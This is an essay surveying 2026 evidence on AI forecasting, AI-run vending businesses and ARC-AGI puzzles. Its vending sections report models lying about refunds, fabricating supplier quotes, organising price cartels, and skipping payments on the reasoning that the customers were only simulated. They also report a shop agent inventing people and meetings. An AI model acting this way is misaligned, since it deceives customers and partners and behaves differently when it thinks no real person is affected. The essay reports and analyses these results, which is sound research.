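The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the contest's two kinds of question. A computer generates *dataset questions* from series such as share prices and economic statistics, such as whether a figure will be higher on a certain date than it is now. *Market questions* come from prediction platforms, where people trade or vote on events, and more often call for judgement about one-off events. Each kind counts for half the overall score.

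The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts in July 2024. Today's AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the organisers must adjust for difficulty. A blogger who writes as Dominus worked through the published code and explains the method for market questions in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). It treats the market price as a probability and subtracts its squared error from the forecaster's Brier score, so a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market averaged 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173.

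In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large in the same direction 41% of the time if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cassi also became the first named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

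Harford reports that by October the index stood at 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI system. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special preparation scored just over 61. In January, Bastani and colleagues had extended the trend and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026. The July result came slightly earlier than that.

The institute acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It was still gathering human forecasts in October, and no results seem to have come out by early December.

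### Metaculus and its fresh human forecasts

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 questions that AI systems ("bots") were also answering. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The questions ranged from Tesla's deliveries to whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing.

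Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on questions outside the shared set, so luck on the shared questions didn't affect which bots it picked. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The table shows the bot team's average score per question on Metaculus's scale, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the Pros did better. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

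| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots made no clear progress for four seasons, then almost caught up with the Pros within a year. In spring, the Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

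Individual bots are further behind the Pros than the bot team is. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer, four Pros did, and bots took four of the top ten places. Luck affects these rankings more than the team scores, because the more individuals there are, the more likely one of them is to have a lucky season.

Combining bots' forecasts helps only up to a point. The best bot of the spring scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots did better. But in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging helps when forecasters are similarly good and make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. Each bot further down the ranking was weaker, and the median of 274 forecasts is roughly a middling bot's forecast. Many bots also run on the same few language models and read the same news, so they probably share mistakes that averaging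 can't remove.

### Objections from the superforecasters' side

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. Its first objection, in *Not So Fast* (July 2026), is that AI systems keep improving while the human score has stayed the same since 2024. This is a real weakness of ForecastBench, whose adjustment for difficulty assumes that beating a market in 2026 is as hard as beating one in 2024. That may be wrong if AI systems now trade in those markets and make the prices more accurate, in which case the comparison would be biased against the AI systems.

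The objection does not apply to Metaculus. Good Judgment praised it for keeping its human forecasts fresh and for finding the Pros ahead "by a large margin". That was a fair summary of the results available in July. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results, in which the large margin had disappeared.

Another complaint is that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. ForecastBench does use the median of the superforecasters' answers, which provides some of the benefit of a group, but a median can't reproduce a discussion in which one person points out something the others missed. Superforecasters who argued with each other and revised their forecasts for weeks might still beat the best AI systems.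 Good Judgment says that no language model has equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though the sample is small.

The company also considers many of the questions too easy or too dependent on data. One "market" question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which anyone with a sports database can analyse. Dominus found that about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. On such a question, forecasts of 96% and 99% differ by only 0.0015 in Brier score if the event happens. Good and mediocre forecasters therefore get similar scores, which makes it easier for a system to be "statistically indistinguishable" from the best.

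The spring results from Metaculus fit the idea that machines do best with numbers. The bots were ahead of the Pros on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The samples were small, though, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

### Copying the market

The most damaging objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices rather than forecasting. On ForecastBench, the prompt for a market question includes a recent market price. Good Judgment points out that an earlier analysis by the contest's organisers found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. A system that copies the price benefits from the work of everyone who traded in that market.

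Dominus tested this objection by comparing 527 entries with the price in their prompts. The objection is correct for most entries, and if anything understated, because 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted that price. ForecastBench's own simple language models scored 51.5 on the index when they couldn't see the price, hardly better than always forecasting 0.5. With the price they scored 68.1, but repeating it unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

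The superforecasters also saw the price, and some of them referred to it in their written reasons. They and Cassi's system are the only two entries that come close to clearly beating it, with adjusted scores of −0.0173 (p = 0.017) and −0.0220 (p = 0.004) respectively. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests, which matters because a few entries would beat the price by luck. Dominus argues that this correction is unnecessary for these two, because other people had already singled them out. That argument is convincing for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi, which drew attention because it had done well on the same leaderboard, perhaps with some luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who similarly said that, with enough attempts, an AI system will eventually pass the human score by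 chance.

Murphy measured how much research adds to the market price by running the same scaffold with and without that price. On market questions, the price alone scored 81.5, the scaffold alone 77.1, and the two together 85.2. Without the price, the system did worse than the market, but it found information that the market had missed. Four other leading systems, including an older one from Cassi, did no better than the price.

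Interest rates are a harder test because so much money is at stake that prices already reflect most of what people know. The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and found it no better and no worse. In its explanations, the system reported relying heavily on market data, according to Good Judgment, which also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low nineties and the AI system put it below 90%. But one correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence, because an overconfident forecaster would have got the same score.

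Superforecasters also beat the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better), with one race still undecided. In the four races it discusses where superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket of a Democratic win, the Democrat won. That might reflect one good judgement about the national mood rather than four independent successes. The comparison included no AI system, so it doesn't show how AI would have done against either.

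### Testing on the past

Live contests are slow, so developers often use *retrospective tests*, in which a system "predicts" events that have already happened. But the answer can leak in if the model's training data includes reports of the event, or if a search returns a page written or updated afterwards.

Murphy's results come from a test like this, with 400 questions from October and November 2025. The questions are more recent than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The scaffold limited leaks through search by filtering pages by date, using another model to check the results, cutting off data series at the right day and blocking the websites that would settle the questions. A later audit put the remaining leakage at 1.5%.

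To measure how much leaked information could help, Murphy also let the system search without a cut-off date. Its score on market questions rose by 14 points, nearly four times its lead over the market price. The effect of a 1.5% leakage rate on the score is hard to estimate, because the system reads many pages and a single leaked page can reveal the answer to a question. The live results from ForecastBench and Metaculus are more trustworthy, since nobody knew the answers when the systems made their forecasts.

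### Do trading profits prove anything?

Some developers cite their earnings instead of contest scores. One founder told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Both figures come from the founders themselves, and people whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it.

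If the figures are right, some real advantage seems a more likely explanation for the first claim than luck. Someone who made only fair bets would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, whatever their strategy. Still, a market with many thousands of customers could produce one such winner by chance.

That advantage doesn't require better judgement, because a trader can profit by finding wrong prices before others do, without being more accurate than the market on average. An AI system can check hundreds of small markets every week, while a person might need hours for each. The founder didn't expect to repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. This also fits the interest-rate result, where the AI system had no edge in a market that many people were watching. The profits are evidence of instrumental rationality, or at least of speed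 and diligence, more than of unusually accurate beliefs.

### Level, but not clearly ahead

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The evidence supports something close to equal. The Metaculus interval for spring runs from nearly five points in the Pros' favour to just over two in the bots' favour, so any remaining gap is small compared with the 20-point gap a year earlier.

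The claim that AI has beaten the best human forecasters rests mostly on the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. In the spring cup, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the firm Preseen came third. On 20 August, partway through the summer cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with Preseen, says these are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier, he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

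The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will never be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that most of the remaining error comes from chance and that good forecasters are already near the limit. In the Brier formula, this would mean that (p − q)² is already small for the best humans and that q(1 − q) accounts for most of their score. The best forecasters' index of about 69 is closer to guessing than to perfect foresight, but it doesn't show how much of their error is avoidable.

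How much is down to chance also depends on what the forecaster knows. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system answered a question about an Ethiopian election by reading official results in Amharic, which left the outcome much less uncertain for the system than for a forecaster who couldn't read them. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. AI should pull ahead as it reads more if the best humans are held back by time and missing information, but scores should level off near where they are now if chance is the main obstacle. Two seasons of near-equal scores at Metaculus are too few to tell which is the case.

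Both kinds of forecasters have also done badly on some subjects, including the speed of AI progress. And the contest questions are mostly about whether something will happen, while decision-makers need to know what will happen *if* they choose one option over another. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts there think AI systems are still behind top superforecasters. These questions are hard to score because we can only observe what follows from the option that was chosen. The institute is therefore testing them in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what would have happened.

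## AI agents that run a small business

Running a small business is a good test of instrumental rationality over time. A forecaster is done with a question after giving a probability, but a shopkeeper has to keep the same goal for months, remember what is on order and correct mistakes before they grow. Since 2025, researchers have had language models run small businesses, first in simulation and then in an office.

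### Why good single decisions need not add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the whole task. It will complete 100 steps with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. It will complete 2,000 steps about once in 500 million attempts. An agent that can repair its mistakes does much better. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step and r is the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs, the chance of completing n steps is

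$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1 - r)\bigr)^{n}$$

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its mistakes, one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. To be as reliable over 2,000 steps with the same error rate, it would have to repair about 99.5% of its mistakes. On long tasks, the ability to recover from mistakes can therefore matter more than making each decision slightly better.

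Most mistakes in a real shop cost only a few dollars, so in that respect the formula is too pessimistic. But it also treats mistakes as independent, when one false belief can lead to a long series of bad decisions.

### Vending-Bench

This happened repeatedly in *Vending-Bench*, a simulation that Backlund and Petersson (2025) deliberately made easy at every step. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems. A language model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them orders, and the goods arrive a few days later. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about what they sell. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. The main model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history,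 so it needs to take notes on anything older. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Each product has a reference price, a normal level of sales and a number for how strongly customers react to price. Suppose a drink costs the shop $1 and sells ten a day at $2, and that each 10% rise in price cuts sales by 15%. The daily profit is $10 at a price of $2, $10.20 at $2.20 and $9.80 at $2.40, so a slightly higher price is best. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety on offer. The final score is the shop's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

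Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no experience of the task played for five hours through the same text interface.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
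| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Sonnet's lead over the human is real, but o3-mini's is doubtful. The human's run covered only 67 simulated days and gained about $5.10 a day. Until their sales stopped, o3-mini gained about $4.70 a day and Sonnet nearly $17. Sonnet also detected that sales rose at weekends, which the human missed.

The models were much less reliable than their averages suggest. Sonnet finished two of its five runs with less than it started with, and in one it sold nothing. Backlund and Petersson expect that people would vary far less, partly because their participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely, but one person's opinion of their own ability doesn't prove this.

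Most of the failures began when a model assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, when they were due later that day. Its attempt to restock then failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models looked for someone to blame or gave up. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages saying it was about to use a tool, without calling it.

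The evidence suggests that the models did not fail because they ran out of memory. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its 30,000-token memory had filled up, and a version of GPT-4o mini with more memory did worse than one with less. Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote hundreds of messages claiming that its business had failed, then used the date on an old email to work out that the goods had arrived, and started selling again.

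### The scores of 2026

Andon Labs has since made the test harder. The new version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to TechFeed, one run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so a model that made an unrecoverable error once in every 1,000 messages, on average, would rarely finish.

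Scores have risen quickly. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro and $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, which took the record from it. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, more than 22 times its starting money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attributes that figure to a contest between several models, but TechFeed specifies that it comes from the test in which a model plays alone. Leading companies have since released stronger models.

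Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Epoch AI concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person could, and Opus 5's earnings would be about 18% of the $63,000. However, that figure is calculated for a strategy and doesn't show what people would earn if they played for a year. An ordinary person might also fall well short of it. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the models miss profitable opportunities than that people would find them.

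### Claude's shop in the office

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the test in a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the workplace chat system Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

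Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but it lost money. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius bought a batch and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

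Customers also found that they could get a better deal by asking. Claudius handed out discount codes over Slack, cut prices it had already quoted and gave away items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense because 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

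On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained it all as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or why it ended.

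Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) covers a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders and a browser for comparing prices. It could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and it mostly stopped having weeks with a loss.

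One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. A compulsory check like this catches many mistakes before they cost the business money.

Adding a second AI as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that the chief executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. Such a supervisor is likely to miss errors it would make itself.

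Claudius was still easy to fool. It and the chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a reported theft, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the shop, the reporters found their own ways to get things for free.

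Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts, and its employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. People also still approved purchases and resolved problems for Claudius.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the vending machine experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. At a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson said that Andon Labs' AI-run store in San Francisco and café in Stockholm had advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired people. This work is much more varied than stocking a fridge, but it doesn't show that the businesses are well run.

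### Consistent and random error

Claudius made two kinds of mistake. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, which was wrong in the same way each time, whereas the blue blazer was a one-off. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They ran a model on the same question many times and split its error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

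$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right order for a shop is always 10 cans. An agent that orders 13 every time has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that orders 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an error of 9. But its average order is right, so all the error is variance and its incoherence is 1. A third agent orders 11 or 15 equally often. Its bias squared is 9 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 31%.

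The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on repairing real software, and on questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being switched off. Most experiments used at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, errors were more random on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

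Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still clearly more incoherent, although about as accurate on average as the shorter ones. Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the randomness. A model might also reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

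Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were just as random or more so, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

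Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. That works for exam answers, but an agent can't average payments it has already made to a supplier. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

There are several reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias squared falls from 9 to 0.5 and variance falls from 1 to 0.5, incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, though total error falls to a tenth of what it was. Varied behaviour can also serve a fixed goal, as when a poker program bluffs at random. To calculate bias, the researchers also needed tasks with a known right answer, which most real businesses don't provide.

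Hägele and colleagues raise the most important limitation themselves. Part of a model's bias can come from training that rewarded something other than what its developers wanted. They think their own tasks contained little of this bias, and worry that it would dominate as the other errors shrink. So the study provides little evidence about how often a capable system will have the wrong goal.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

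In 2025, the models tested on Vending-Bench mostly failed to pursue the goal they had been given. The leading models of 2026 pursue it well, but sometimes by means the owner would not want. Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had paid a refund when it hadn't, and misled suppliers about its past purchases. In the Arena, a version of the test in which several models run competing vending machines at one location, it organised a price cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model congratulated itself on the result.

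Opus 5 made up competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 price truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models, according to TechFeed.

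One defence of the models is that their instructions told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and bluffing is normal in many games. They may also have known that nobody could be hurt. In a quote on a slide from Andon Labs' conference talk, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Behaviour in a simulation may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a real shop. But a model that behaves well only when it thinks the customers are real could do harm whenever it mistakes real customers for simulated ones.

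Greater instrumental rationality would not solve this problem, because it leaves the goal unchanged. Suppose an agent cares only about money and owes a customer $3. If refusing to pay has a 10% chance of losing the agent $10 in future profit, refusing costs $1 on average, so the agent keeps the $3. Better forecasts would only help it judge which customers it can safely cheat. It will pay reliably only if its goal gives weight to honesty, or if someone else makes cheating expensive enough.

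Results from other models suggest that honest agents can earn either more or less than deceptive ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception in that model, although it still took part in some cartels, and it earned less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that deception returned in Fable 5, the next model covered, which also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026).

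## The ARC puzzles and learning something new

Language models train on a lot of text about running a shop, so a good result on Vending-Bench partly reflects what they already know. Testing how a system copes with something unfamiliar requires tasks that nobody could have prepared it for. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a set of puzzles for this purpose in 2019. AI systems did badly on them for five years. The third version of the test came out in March 2026, and a model matched people on it less than six months later.

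### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they compared programs with people at chess, Go or video games. A score at any one task depends heavily on what the system knew beforehand and how much it practised. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, engineers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like without making it any better at learning.

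Chess misleads people because strong human players, who weren't born knowing the game, must have used a general ability to learn that would also have worked for law or carpentry. Deep Blue instead got its chess knowledge from its engineers. Chollet would say that the engineers had the intelligence and the program was a product of it. He concluded that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire a broad range of new skills. He accepted that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the task done.

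Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, his measure is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of} \; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

where "difficulty" means how far the task goes beyond what the learner has already met. Legg and Hutter's score, by contrast, counts only the rewards an agent earns and deducts nothing for a head start.

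Suppose two learners both reach 80% on a new task of difficulty 1, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000, and each began with knowledge worth 10 examples. The fast learner scores 0.8/(10 + 10) = 0.04. The slow one scores 0.8/(10 + 10,000), or about 0.00008, which is about 500 times lower, although a test of skill would rate them equal. But if the fast learner had begun with knowledge worth 10,000 examples, it would also score about 0.00008. So speed of learning is only informative if you know what the learner started with, which is very hard to measure in language models.

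*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that this kind of efficiency is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because a doctor who took twenty years to become excellent still makes excellent decisions. Chollet's measure is more useful for asking how a narrow system could become general than for judging how well a system does in a field it already knows.

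### Puzzles made of coloured squares

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and its original version is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 cells wide and 30 high, in ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In a typical puzzle, the first grid of each pair has several green outlines on a black background. In the second, the black cells inside every closed outline have turned yellow, and nothing else has changed. The new grid contains an outline with a gap one cell wide. The correct answer leaves the inside of that outline black, because it isn't closed. Most people see this quickly, but a program that had only learned to put yellow inside green shapes would get it wrong.

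Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles doesn't help much. The rules rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that an object stays the same when it moves, or that one thing can be inside another. Chollet restricted the rules this way to make the "prior knowledge" in his formula as similar as possible for people and machines.

Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best of 913 teams in a 2020 contest scored about 20%, with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. By 2024 the top contest score was 53.5%. The main advance was test-time training, in which a neural network briefly trains on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve.

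Making language models larger did not solve the puzzles, which take people about 30 seconds each. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answer without reasoning first. OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length, made the breakthrough in December 2024. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the contests, first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 per puzzle, then raised the estimate to about $200, which would put the stronger run at over $30,000 per puzzle.

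ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but a puzzle may need several rules applied in sequence, or a rule that depends on what a symbol stands for. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and at least two people solved each one. The average time was about five minutes. No AI system scored above 5% in early 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. A scaffold that the start-up Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, at $30 per puzzle.

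According to The Decoder, Poetiq's scaffold has a model write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program and fixes any errors. This works well because the example pairs include their answers, so the system can test a rule before using it on the new grid. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things out. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

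The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number for a typical person who completed the level. If h is 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A model that beats the human figure can earn a small bonus, which can't make up for levels it fails to finish. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. Squaring also means that a model could finish every level and still score just 25%, if it always took twice as many actions as people did.

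ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two of them finished. So when ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, and an individual would usually solve fewer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI was arguing at the time that the test underrated its models, but we should expect an average well below 100% given how ARC Prize chose the games.

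Models began close to zero: Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, in a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The median includes only testers who completed the level.

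ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where each object was, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze game, then added others to deal with the guards and predict the patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened.

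MuZero also built a model of each game and planned with it, but it needed the equivalent of weeks or years of play and a separate trained network for every game. Astra used the same network for every game and learned each one while playing it. This shows that one trained system can learn many unfamiliar tasks quickly, which AlphaZero and its relatives could not do. It doesn't show that Astra is a stronger player than MuZero, because the games Astra played are simpler than chess or Go and have far fewer moves.

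Newer models have since matched or overtaken Astra. The table combines ARC Prize's results list with figures from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model, with month of result in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
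| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't state in its list which setup produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it can't be the standard one if Faisal's figure of 81.2% is right. The order of the models also depends on the setup, with Fable 5.2 ahead of both Astra models in the standard setup and behind them in the other.

### Is the scaffold part of the intelligence?

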